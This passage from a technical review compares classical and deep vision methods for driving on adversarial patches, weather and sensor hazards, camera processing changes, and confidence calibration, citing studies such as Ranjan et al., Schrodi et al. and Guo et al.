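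Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also measured the effect on logistic regression, another linear method. They trained it to distinguish 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 percent of the images. After they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99 percent. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily because each pixel is essentially either ink or paper. They note that many readers had thought adversarial examples were a flaw of deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem".

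For a neural network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss J:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

This shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation. It altered pixel values by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, yet changed the output of GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Engineers choose nearly linear components because these are easy to train.

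That conclusion about deep networks is contested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network is linear in the region around an image. Many networks consist of linear pieces, which can be counted along the path from an original image to its altered version. The path crossed many pieces, usually more than paths in random directions did. The linear calculation is exact for a linear support vector machine, but deep networks may be vulnerable partly for other reasons.

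Depth can also help defend against altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both original and altered images, and its error on altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. A linear classifier can gain much less from this training, because its score cannot stay constant around each training image and still differ between images. A radial basis function network, another shallow model, assigns high confidence only to images close to a typical example. It still misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent. Such models handle ordinary variation poorly, though, so they are an unlikely choice for recognising pedestrians.

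### Attacking hand-designed features and written rules

These experiments gave attackers direct control over the classifier's inputs, which were pixels or keyword counts. The gradient-histogram detector is harder to attack. An attacker can change the pixels, but not the 3,780 histogram values one at a time, because each pixel affects several of them. Biggio and colleagues note that, in general, an attacker may know which feature values would mislead a classifier but not which real object would produce them. They suggest changing the object in small steps, each chosen to move its features toward those values.

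Uniform brightening would not affect the histograms, but other small changes might have a large effect because of the contrast correction. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a dark coat differ by 2 grey levels. Changing each by 2 levels in opposite directions can reverse the difference, and the correction then amplifies the reversed edge. The same change hardly matters on a bright jacket where the two pixels differ by 50 levels. The detector may therefore be easiest to attack in dark parts of an image, though this is inferred from its formulas rather than from a test.

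Attacking the boosted detectors that were common in Brandão's comparison would require a different search method. Boosting often combines decisions that switch abruptly at a threshold, so the score changes in jumps and has no gradient the attacker can use. Biggio and colleagues expected that other search methods could extend their attack to such classifiers, including decision trees, but they did not test this.

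The illustrative lidar rule accepts clusters up to 1 metre wide as pedestrians, so it would miss a pedestrian carrying a sheet of plywood 1.2 metres wide. Anyone who reads the rule can predict this without mathematics, and the plywood is plainly visible from the roadside. The rule has no counterpart to the nearly invisible image change, in which thousands of tiny effects add up, because it uses only three measurements and compares each with its own limits.

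Nearly invisible changes to an image can alter a system's output when its score combines many inputs. Learning from data makes such scores common, since no engineer would set thousands of weights by hand, but they do not have to come from a deep network.

### A patch that disrupts motion estimates

Optical flow is the apparent motion of each point in an image between two video frames. A driving system can use it to detect, for instance, that a cyclist is crossing the road. Optical flow allows an unusually direct comparison between old and new methods, because both take the same two images and produce the same kind of output.

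The classical approach looks for a horizontal shift u and a vertical shift v at each pixel that minimise

Σ ρ(I(x, y, t) − I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)) + a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring shifts.

I is the brightness of the image at a given place and time, and ρ is a function that grows with the difference in brightness. The first part favours shifts that match each point with one of the same brightness in the next frame. The penalty is there because neighbouring points usually move together. An engineer can write down this calculation without any training data. Deep networks instead learn from examples to predict the shifts directly, which is much faster.

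Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, attacked five deep networks with a small round patch. They pasted it at the same position in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windscreen, so the correct motion within the patch was zero. They then optimised its pattern to reverse the direction of the network's motion estimates, while varying the patch's position, angle and size so that it would work anywhere in the image. They used about 32,000 frames from KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car.

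They also made a single patch intended to work on many methods, by optimising it against the networks FlowNet2 and PWC-Net at once. They then tested it on all five networks and on two classical methods, EpicFlow and LDOF, with the patch moving realistically as part of the street scene. The table gives the average endpoint error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and the true shift.

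| Method | Type | Error without patch | Error with patch | Change | Optimised against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Deep | 14.56 | 86.12 | +492% | Indirectly, as part of FlowNet2 |
| FlowNet2 | Deep | 11.90 | 36.13 | +203% | Yes |
| PWC-Net | Deep | 11.03 | 11.01 | 0% | Yes |
| SpyNet | Deep | 20.26 | 20.39 | +1% | No |
| Back2Future | Deep | 17.49 | 17.44 | 0% | No |
| EpicFlow | Classical | 4.52 | 4.66 | +3% | No |
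| LDOF | Classical | 9.20 | 9.17 | 0% | No |

In FlowNetC and FlowNet2, a patch covering about half a percent of the image could disturb the optical flow estimates in up to half of the image. Ranjan and colleagues also printed the patch, placed it in a real scene and filmed it. FlowNetC's estimates deteriorated badly but recovered when someone stood in front of the patch.

This patch clearly did not affect the two classical methods, EpicFlow and LDOF, but Ranjan and colleagues never optimised a patch against them. Their result shows that a patch made for deep networks does not transfer to these methods, but it does not show that the methods resist attacks. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same lack of transfer between two nearly identical networks, even though both were vulnerable.

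The evidence of robustness is stronger for some of the deep networks than for the two classical methods, because neither classical method was tested with patches optimised against it. Ranjan and colleagues also optimised separate patches against each network, in four sizes. The largest covered 4.8 percent of the image and raised FlowNetC's error by 555 percent, but PWC-Net's by only 13 percent and SpyNet's by 4 percent. However, SpyNet's error was high even without a patch.

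### Stripes behind a small window

Ranjan and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the encoder-decoder design of FlowNetC and FlowNet2. An encoder condenses the image into a coarse summary, and a decoder expands the summary into a full set of estimates. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a counterexample. FlowNetS, a sibling of FlowNetC, has the same general design but was hardly vulnerable. With an optimised patch 102 pixels across in the worst possible position, FlowNetS's error rose from 14.33 to 17.35, while FlowNetC's rose from 11.50 to 52.66. (Thomas Brox had helped to develop both of these networks, and also LDOF.)

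Unlike its sibling network, FlowNetC has a correlation layer. This layer compares a small region of the first frame with regions at various shifts in the second frame and scores how well each one matches. If one shift clearly scores highest, it is probably the true motion. Researchers had used correlation to estimate optical flow since the early days of the field, long before deep learning.

Repeating patterns make such a comparison ambiguous. If vertical stripes repeat every 4 pixels and are viewed through a hole that hides their ends, a shift of 1 pixel to the right looks the same as a shift of 5 pixels to the right or 3 to the left. If the stripes don't move, shifts of 4 and 8 pixels match as well as a shift of zero. This is a form of the aperture problem, which was well known in classical motion estimation. A larger hole helps because it shows surroundings that do not repeat.

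In a network, the hole corresponds to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one of the values being compared. FlowNetC's receptive field before the correlation layer is only 31 by 31 pixels, so in the middle of a patch 102 pixels across, the field contains only the patch. Many shifts then match equally well, and according to Schrodi and colleagues, later layers spread these false matches into the surrounding image, where they outnumber the correct ones. At the same stage, the receptive field is 106 by 106 pixels in RAFT, a later network, and 631 by 631 in PWC-Net.

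To check that the correlation layer was responsible, they replaced parts of the network's internal calculation:

1. Paste a patch of random noise at some position, run FlowNetC and save the intermediate results.
2. Put the adversarial patch in the same position and run the network again.
3. During this second run, replace the results of one layer with the saved ones, and measure the error.

With the adversarial patch and no replacement, the average error was 25.95. Replacing the output of the correlation layer lowered it to 12.67, close to the error without a patch, and replacing the layer's inputs lowered it to 11.31. Replacing the results on the FlowNetC path that bypasses the correlation layer did not help, and the error rose to 28.36.

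If repetition alone causes the failure, an attacker should not need to optimise anything. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin black and white vertical stripes and pasted it into the images. The table gives the errors for a disc 102 pixels across, in a typical position and in the worst position.

| Network | Receptive field before correlation, in pixels | Without disc | Typical position | Worst position |
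|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| FlowNetS | No correlation layer | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | Contains FlowNetC | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| PWC-Net | 631 | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 106 | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |

The hand-drawn stripes affected FlowNetC almost as much as an optimised patch. They worked best when they were thin, high in contrast, and vertical or horizontal. (In some cases the error fell slightly with the disc, probably because the disc covered points that were harder to estimate than its own zero motion.)

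In the worst position, the stripes harmed FlowNet2 considerably more than an optimised patch of the same size, which raised its error only to 12.40. The optimisation evidently missed the most harmful pattern, so the low figures for tailored patches reflect only what one search could achieve, and a better search might find more harmful patches.

### Repairing the network

Schrodi and colleagues then put more layers before FlowNetC's correlation layer, which enlarged its receptive field from 31 to 103 pixels. They also adopted RAFT's training procedure. The new version, Robust FlowNetC, had an error of 9.95 without the striped disc and 13.08 with it in the worst position, compared with 46.12 for the original.

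The better training may explain some of the improvement, but two further experiments point to the receptive field as a cause. In the first, which compared FlowNetC variants with receptive fields between 19 and 103 pixels, larger fields reduced the damage. The second deliberately weakened RAFT by replacing its encoder with FlowNetC's original one and removing a separate part that supplies context. RAFT's error without the disc rose only from 5.86 to 6.33, but its error with the disc in the worst position rose from 8.69 to 19.12.

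This failure therefore has an old mechanism, since a classical method that compared small windows without using their surroundings would face the same ambiguity at a fence or a striped barrier. But the network's later layers spread the error across the image. Adding layers before the correlation layer was part of the fix. Schrodi and colleagues also tried enlarging the receptive field without extra layers, by spacing out the pixels that each filter uses. That also made the network less vulnerable, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

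Ranjan and colleagues had reported that a tailored patch 153 pixels across raised FlowNet2's error by 400 percent, but Schrodi and colleagues traced much of this increase to how the images were prepared. FlowNet2 and FlowNetC were trained on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, with the average colour subtracted, but Ranjan's team had scaled them from −1 to 1. The patch raised FlowNet2's error from 11.82 to 43.14 with that scaling, but only from 10.07 to 13.36 with the correct scaling. FlowNetC remained vulnerable, though correct scaling reduced its error with the same patch from 197 to 52. The mistake probably also contributed to the 492 percent increase in the earlier table. A mismatch between training and use can happen with any learned component, and a wrongly scaled image would also disrupt a classical method with fixed brightness thresholds.

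The repair did not protect Robust FlowNetC against changes to the whole image. Schrodi and colleagues slightly altered every pixel, tailoring the changes to a particular pair of frames, and could make the networks report almost any motion they wanted. One network's output showed the number 42. The attack also worked on RAFT and PWC-Net. It requires access to the network and to the camera images before the network processes them, so someone with only a printed poster could not carry it out. A single pattern of small changes meant to work on every image had little effect.

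Training on altered images made the networks more robust to these attacks, but it also raised RAFT's error on ordinary images, from 5.47 to 5.96 when training used the smallest changes and to 10.15 when it used the largest. Schrodi and colleagues describe the effect on RAFT as minor, which fits the rise to 5.96 better than the rise to 10.15.

### A hand-written filter under attack

By 2023 the original FlowNetC had become unusual in its vulnerability to patches. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) optimised patches against seven networks and measured how far each patch moved the flow estimates outside its own area. The average was 73.74 pixels for FlowNetC, 1.78 for Robust FlowNetC and 0.33 for RAFT. GMA and FlowFormer, which were among the most accurate networks at the time, averaged 0.56 and 0.57.

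Scheurer and colleagues were mainly interested in two filters that engineers designed to protect networks from patches. Both divide the image into overlapping blocks, add up how abruptly the brightness changes in each block and mark the block as suspicious if the sum exceeds a threshold. One filter, local gradient smoothing, then darkens the suspicious areas, while the other fills them in with colours from their edges. An engineer can read and check every step, so these filters show what happens when someone deliberately attacks a hand-written image rule.

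The thresholds give no useful gradient, which seems to protect against the usual search. Scheurer and colleagues got around this by using the real filter to calculate the output and a simpler function to calculate the gradient. They also penalised abrupt brightness changes in the patch to keep it below the threshold. The table shows how many pixels the patches moved the estimates on average.

| Network | Filter | Patch made without regard to the filter | Patch made to evade the filter |
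|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | None | 73.74 | Does not apply |
| FlowNetC | Darkening | 3.75 | 23.36 |
| FlowNetC | Filling in | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| RAFT | None | 0.33 | Does not apply |
| RAFT | Darkening | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| RAFT | Filling in | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The filter that fills in suspicious areas was nearly useless against a patch designed to defeat it, even though both filters looked highly effective in tests of FlowNetC with the ordinary patch. EpicFlow and LDOF are quite different from these filters and may well be more robust, but their good results also come from tests with a patch that wasn't designed against them.

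The filters made RAFT's estimates worse even with the ordinary patch. They also marked harmless parts of the street as suspicious and destroyed details that the network needed. Without a patch, the darkening filter raised RAFT's average error from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels. A patch could then change the estimates just by changing which areas the filter marked. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this with a plain checkerboard, which had little effect on RAFT alone but a much larger effect when a filter was added.

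A classical method could be useful alongside a network even if it is not robust itself. If a patch disrupts FlowNetC but not LDOF, their estimates will disagree over a large part of the image, and the vehicle can treat the disagreement as a warning. An attacker would then have to find a pattern that misleads both methods in the same way. This may be difficult, since the patch that Ranjan and colleagues optimised against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together affected only FlowNet2.

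## Weather, glare and sensor noise in classical and deep vision

Rain, fog, low sun and sensor noise can spoil images, and vision software struggled with bad images long before deep networks. Brittleness, supposedly a problem of deep learning, covers these conditions as well as deliberate attacks. Some engineers have listed difficult conditions without any particular algorithm in mind. *CV-HAZOP*, published by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues in 2015, contains one such list with 947 entries.

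### A hazard list built from guide words

HAZOP (hazard and operability) is a method of risk analysis from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a plant into parts, name the quantities that matter in each part, and combine each quantity with a fixed set of guide words. For example, combining "more" with the pressure in a pipe leads them to ask what happens if the pressure rises above the planned level.

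Zendel and colleagues applied the method to vision by tracing light from its source, through a medium such as air, to one or more objects and then to an observer, whose optics and electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. They count anything along this path that causes a loss of information as a hazard. Their model has seven locations with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Some have no sensible meaning and others have several, so the team ended up with 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts worked on the analysis for a year.

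The table shows some of the entries in simplified form.

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object | Reflectance | As well as | The object has both shiny and dull surfaces | Glare distorts recognition |
| Object | Texture | No | The surface has no texture | The software finds no reliable match |
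| Several objects | Reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The software takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Several objects | Position | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The software confuses them |
| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Dark areas lose detail |

"Other than" means that something else has completely replaced what the engineers expected, as when a lamp casts a pattern instead of even light.

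### Stereo matching on a blank wall

The entry for an object without texture describes a classic failure of stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If d is this shift in pixels, called the disparity, the distance is

Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a disparity of 30 pixels means 10 metres and a disparity of 10 pixels means 30 metres.

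Block matching is a rule-based way to find the disparity. The software takes a small window around a point in the left image L and compares it with windows at different shifts in the right image R. For each shift it adds up the differences in brightness,

C(d) = Σ |L(x, y) − R(x − d, y)|,

and picks the shift with the lowest cost. Suppose that three neighbouring pixels on a brick wall have the values 40, 90 and 60 in the left image. At the correct shift the right image has 41, 89 and 60, so the cost is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. At other shifts the window covers different bricks and the cost is much higher. On a smooth white wall, every pixel is 120 or 121. The table compares the two walls, again with invented values.

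| Disparity | Distance | Cost on bricks | Cost on white wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 10 m | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 m | 77 | 1 |
| 6 | 50 m | 76 | 2 |

On the white wall, all the shifts between the two camera images match almost equally well, so sensor noise determines which one the software picks. Here the wall is 10 metres away, but the software estimates 30 metres, and its estimate may change in the next frame. A larger matching window helps only if it includes an edge or a mark on the wall.

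On the road, the side of a clean white trailer blocking the lane could take the place of the wall. The functional insufficiency is the method's dependence on local detail, and the triggering condition is the blank trailer. The method wrongly outputs a distance of 30 metres, which could make the car brake too late.

Overexposure can have the same effect on a textured surface. If low sun pushes every pixel on the brick wall to the maximum value of 255, the bricks disappear from the image and the costs become equal.

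Reflections cause a different error, because a clear match can still put an object in the wrong place. When both cameras see a street lamp reflected in a puddle, block matching correctly measures the distance to the mirror image, so a lamp 5 metres above the road appears 5 metres below it.

Fog weakens the image detail that both classical and deep vision need. In a standard model of fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−βZ), where β is the density of the fog and Z is the distance to the object, and scattered light replaces the rest. With β = 0.03 per metre, which limits visibility to about 100 metres, only 22 percent of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera. A difference of 40 grey levels across an edge shrinks to about 9. A classical detector that ignores differences below 15 levels would miss this edge, whereas a network might learn to use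 it if its training images included enough fog. Neither can recover an edge that has become weaker than the sensor noise.

Deep stereo networks still have trouble with the same surfaces as classical methods. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RoSe*, report that the networks' feature extractors struggle with reflective and textureless areas in bad weather. *RobuSTereo* (2025) describes how wet roads act as mirrors and often lead to errors in the estimated position of the ground. These hazards come from the scene and from matching two images, so replacing the classical matching rule with a network does not remove them.

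### Testing the list on stereo methods

Zendel and colleagues checked whether their entries matched real difficulties for stereo vision. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, 552 not applicable and 106 impossible to determine from existing test images. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three datasets, two of indoor scenes and KITTI, which was recorded from a car. They outlined the affected areas and ran six stereo methods, none of them a deep network. A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels.

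All six methods had higher error rates in the outlined areas than in whole images. The rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high, with an average of about 1.6 across the 18 combinations of method and dataset. As a control, the team placed boxes of the same size at random, and the error rates there were similar to those for whole images. In a later statistical test, the difference was significant overall, but not for one of the six methods on its own.

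Three of the methods discarded results on surfaces with too little texture, and the test counted these gaps as errors. For a car, a gap is safer than a wrong distance, because the planner can at least detect that information is missing. The error rates therefore include some cases where a hand-written check worked as intended.

The results for KITTI were the least reliable. Its reference distances come from a laser scanner, which had trouble with many of the same hazards, such as reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. Only 37 percent of the pixels in the outlined areas had a reference distance. A second sensor can therefore share the first one's weaknesses, even if it works on a different principle.

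Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, included a network in a similar test. They reduced the list to 117 specific entries for stereo vision and found 48 of them in five groups of datasets. They ran several classical methods and MC-CNN, which uses a network to compare image patches. Images with hazards were concentrated among the difficult ones for every method, including MC-CNN.

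That result fits an argument in a project description by AIT (2014), the Austrian research institute behind the list, that hazards which affected earlier systems are likely to challenge new ones. Engineers have since used the list for learned systems too. Willers and colleagues recommend it for judging how thoroughly test data cover situations that are difficult for deep networks. *WildDash*, a test collection of driving scenes, labels the hazards in each image so that developers can score an algorithm separately on each hazard.

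The tests show that experts can predict where vision software will have trouble. They provide less evidence about how many such conditions the experts missed, because the team examined only areas that matched an entry.

### Eight programs and a changed camera

A camera's own processing can also cause errors. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) examines whether switching off processing steps that only make pictures look better to people can save energy. The study is useful for comparing deep and classical vision because it tested five programs based on deep networks and three classical ones.

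Three of the steps turned out to matter:

- Denoising reduces random variation in the pixel values.
- Demosaicing fills in colours. Each pixel on the sensor measures only red, green or blue, and the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels.
- Gamma compression spreads out the dark brightness values and squeezes the bright ones together.

Buckler and colleagues converted ordinary images back into approximate raw sensor data, then reprocessed them with selected steps switched off. The table shows the main results for the classical programs. The error measures differ between programs, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

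| Program | Task | Change | Normal error | Error after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMVG | Reconstructing a scene from photographs | No gamma compression | 0.408 | No usable result |
| Farneback | Optical flow | No demosaicing | 0.227 | 0.448 |
| SGBM | Stereo matching | Sensor noise added | 0.245 | 0.425 |

OpenMVG failed at its first main step, finding distinctive points that it can recognise in several photographs. Neither of the two hand-designed methods it used, one of which was SIFT, found enough points.

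Suppose, for example, that two neighbouring surfaces in a shadow reflect 1 and 1.5 percent of the maximum brightness. Without gamma compression, a camera with 256 levels records them as 3 and 4, a difference of 1 level. With a typical gamma compression, which raises the brightness to the power of 1/2.2, it records them as 31 and 38, a difference of 7 levels. A point detector that requires a difference of 5 levels finds the edge only in the gamma-compressed image.

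A further experiment supports this explanation. Buckler and colleagues left out gamma compression but spaced the sensor's brightness levels logarithmically, which also gives more levels to dark areas. Without any change to the programs, OpenMVG worked again, with an error of 0.454, and Farneback's error was 0.33, compared with 0.54 for evenly spaced levels.

The networks were generally less affected than the classical programs. When demosaicing and gamma compression were the only image-processing steps left, the error of ResNet44, a 44-layer image classifier, rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percent. But three networks that worked on very small images were sensitive to missing demosaicing, and removing gamma compression made features harder to detect for both networks and classical programs.

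However, Buckler and colleagues retrained the networks for each version of the camera but describe no similar adjustment of the classical programs, such as lowering OpenMVG's detection thresholds. The comparison therefore shows how well networks adapt when developers can retrain them, which is an advantage during development, but not how they perform when a lens ages or a supplier changes the camera's software after the network's weights have been fixed. The tasks also differed, since none of the classical programs classified images and none of the networks estimated optical flow or stereo depth.

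The results are still evidence against Abrecht and colleagues' view that domain mismatch is specific to deep learning. All three classical programs depended on a particular kind of image, although none had learned from training data. Their designers had built that dependence into the features and thresholds, probably without writing it down as a requirement.

### Errors in rain and errors added by rain

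Researchers now usually measure robustness by adding artificial corruptions to clean images. A 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich made this approach popular for image classification, and others extended it to object detection and depth estimation. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to optical flow, stereo vision and scene flow (3D motion). It applies 20 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, frost, rain and snow, to a computer-generated dataset. The raindrops and snowflakes move through the scene in 3D, so they appear in the right places in both camera views and in successive frames.

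Comparing methods on such a benchmark requires first deciding what "robust" means. Suppose an old and a new stereo method get the following shares of distances wrong (the numbers are invented).

| Method | Clear weather | Rain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block matching | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Deep network | 4% | 14% | 10 points |

In rain, the network gets 14 percent wrong, compared with 26 percent for block matching. But its error increases more from clear weather to rain, both in percentage points and relative to where it started, growing by a factor of 3.5 instead of 1.3. The absolute error is the relevant measure for choosing a method to use in rain. The increase matters for testing, because developers who test only in clear weather will underestimate the network's error in rain much more than that of block matching.

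Oei and colleagues measure stability rather than either of these. Their score is the distance between a model's outputs on the clean and corrupted versions of an image. They point out that a model that always gives the same output would be perfectly stable but useless. The table shows some of their results for optical flow, in pixels.

| Network | Error on clean images | Change with Gaussian noise | Change with rain |
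|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 1.49 | 16.73 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 4.70 | 8.60 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 1.33 | 63.71 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 7.43 | 42.41 |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 2.22 | 18.20 |

When the change is large, it is also a good guide to the absolute error, because the error in rain differs from the change by at most the clean error. The error in rain is therefore between about 41 and 44 pixels for RAFT and between 14 and 22 for SPyNet. SPyNet is much less accurate than RAFT on clean images but more accurate in this artificial rain. GMFlow and FlowNet2 have similar errors on clean images, but GMFlow is far more robust to rain and FlowNet2 to noise.

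Most errors caused by rain occur around the drops. When Oei and colleagues excluded all pixels altered by rain from the score, it changed by at most 5 percent. The more accurate networks tended to keep errors close to the drops, while others spread them across the background. A classical method that penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring estimates could also spread errors, but all 17 models in the benchmark are learned, so it does not compare them with classical methods.

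Stereo networks were particularly sensitive to noise. Gaussian noise changed one LEAStereo version's disparity estimates by an average of 81 pixels, while its average error on clean images was 3.9 pixels. SGBM, the classical stereo program that Buckler and colleagues tested, was also sensitive to noise. The two tests used different images and measures, so the results do not show whether classical or deep stereo methods are more sensitive to noise.

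Artificial corruptions only approximate bad conditions on the road. To check their relevance, Oei and colleagues selected the noisiest tenth of the images in KITTI and found that networks that were relatively stable under artificial noise mostly did relatively well on those images too. They did not make the same comparison for rain or snow, and they left glare and dust to future work.

### Conditions that engineers would not list

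The hazard list includes some very unlikely conditions, such as a cracked lens, a rainbow, two parallel mirrors facing each other and a camera that delivers a negative image. Zendel and colleagues could not find any of these in a stereo dataset in 2017. They also could not find static sensor noise or wrong gamma mapping, which resemble the changes that Buckler and colleagues tested. Engineers had therefore already described the conditions behind many failures of deep networks in bad images.

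The list is less suited to failures that depend on the training data, because it defines a hazard as a loss of information. Networks trained mostly on cows in meadows often fail to recognise a cow on a beach, even when the photograph is well lit and contains all the information needed. An engineer who considers only light, objects and cameras has no reason to list a beach, or the copyright tag that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. That classifier is not a deep network, so failures of this kind are not specific to deep learning.

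It is also harder to predict how much a listed condition will degrade a deep network's performance. The formula for block matching shows in advance that a blank wall will cause problems, but nothing comparably simple predicts that FlowNet2 will resist noise and fail in rain. Oei and colleagues suggest that networks built from several stages may resist noise because they refine their estimates step by step, but this is an explanation after the fact.

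Combinations of conditions are a problem for every method. The 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs and almost 4 million groups of three, such as fog, a wet road and a dirty lens. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that developers who try to cover the list systematically with test data face this combinatorial explosion. They can leave out impossible combinations but must still choose which of the rest to test.

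A direct test would run a classical method and a deep network on the same drives, then have experts match the failures to the list without knowing which method had produced them. If many more of the network's failures matched no entry, that would be evidence that deep networks fail in conditions engineers do not foresee. Neither Zendel's team nor Oei's ran such a test.

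## Confidence scores that cannot be trusted

A detector that fails in fog or glare does less harm if it reports low confidence when it fails, because the vehicle can then rely on another sensor, slow down or hand control back to the driver. Willers and colleagues list unreliable confidence among their concerns about deep learning because networks tend to be overconfident and can become arbitrarily confident about inputs far from their training data.

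Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a detector outputs 100 pedestrian detections with a confidence of 0.9 each, about 90 of them should be real. If only 70 are, the detector is overconfident by 0.2.

A gap of that size can change what the vehicle does. Suppose a camera detector has 0.9 confidence that the road is clear, while a radar gives a probability of 0.8 that a pedestrian is on it. If a clear road and a pedestrian were equally likely beforehand and the sensors err independently, the combined odds of a pedestrian are 1/9 × 4, a probability of 0.31. But if the camera is right only 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.9, the correct odds are 3/7 × 4, a probability of 0.63.

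The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is the average stated confidence. If a second group of 100 detections has a confidence of 0.6 and 55 are right, the error over both groups is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125. A low value does not make a detector useful. If 60 percent of all candidates are pedestrians, a detector that gives every candidate 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any of them apart.

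### Turning a margin into a probability

The score f(x) of a support vector machine can be any number, and its training does not tie a score such as 3 to a particular probability.

In 1999 John Platt proposed a correction, now called Platt scaling, that passes the score through an S-shaped curve:

P(pedestrian) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f(x) + B)).

Developers fit A and B on labelled examples held out from training, because a classifier may separate its own training data perfectly, and the fitted curve would then jump straight from 0 to 1. With A = −2 and B = 0, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 1 becomes 0.88 and a score of 3 becomes 0.998. Platt also softened the targets. With 98 pedestrians among the examples, the target for a pedestrian is (98 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.99 instead of 1.

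Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, medical data and particle physics. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and used another 1,000 to fit corrections to its predicted probabilities. The table shows the typical pattern before correction.

| Method | Stated probabilities |
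|---|---|
| Support vector machines, boosted trees, boosted stumps | Too close to the middle |
| Naive Bayes | Too close to 0 and 1 |
| Random forests | Good on some problems, too close to the middle on others |
| Neural networks, logistic regression, bagged trees | Good on most problems |

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that boosting and support vector machines, the usual classifiers in shallow pedestrian detectors, were badly calibrated. Their probabilities were underconfident, which can also be dangerous. If detections with a stated probability of 0.7 are right 90 percent of the time, a planner that ignores everything below 0.8 discards many correct detections. For support vector machines, some of the underconfidence may come from how the scores were converted to probabilities. The lowest score was mapped to 0 and the highest to 1, so a few extreme scores could push all the others towards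 the middle. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities of all the methods tested.

Overconfidence also existed before deep learning. Naive Bayes, for example, treats its features as independent within each class. If three features all respond to the same edge and each favours a pedestrian by 4 to 1, it multiplies them to get 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985, although the evidence supports only 0.8. Hand-written sensor fusion has the same problem if it treats two cameras blinded by the sun as independent evidence.

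The confidence scores of neural networks in 2005 needed no correction on most problems. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that such a network is a linear classifier on its hidden units whose output passes through an S-shaped curve, much like a support vector machine after Platt scaling.

### Overconfident networks in 2017

Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was no longer true. They measured calibration on six collections of images and four of text. The table compares the calibration error, calculated with 15 bins, of LeNet, a 1998 design, and several versions of ResNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object. The last column gives the error after temperature scaling, a simplified form of Platt scaling.

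| Images | Network | Layers | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 5 | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |

The difference is large on CIFAR-100 but only about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, so the effect of the newer design depends heavily on the task.

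Guo and colleagues also varied one property at a time. On CIFAR-100, calibration error grew substantially as they added layers to a fixed-width ResNet and as they widened a 14-layer ResNet. Even the smallest of these networks was somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation, a step that stabilises training, worsened the calibration of a six-layer network, and a weaker penalty on large weights worsened that of the 110-layer ResNet. They offer a plausible mechanism for the overconfidence but do not claim to have proved its cause.

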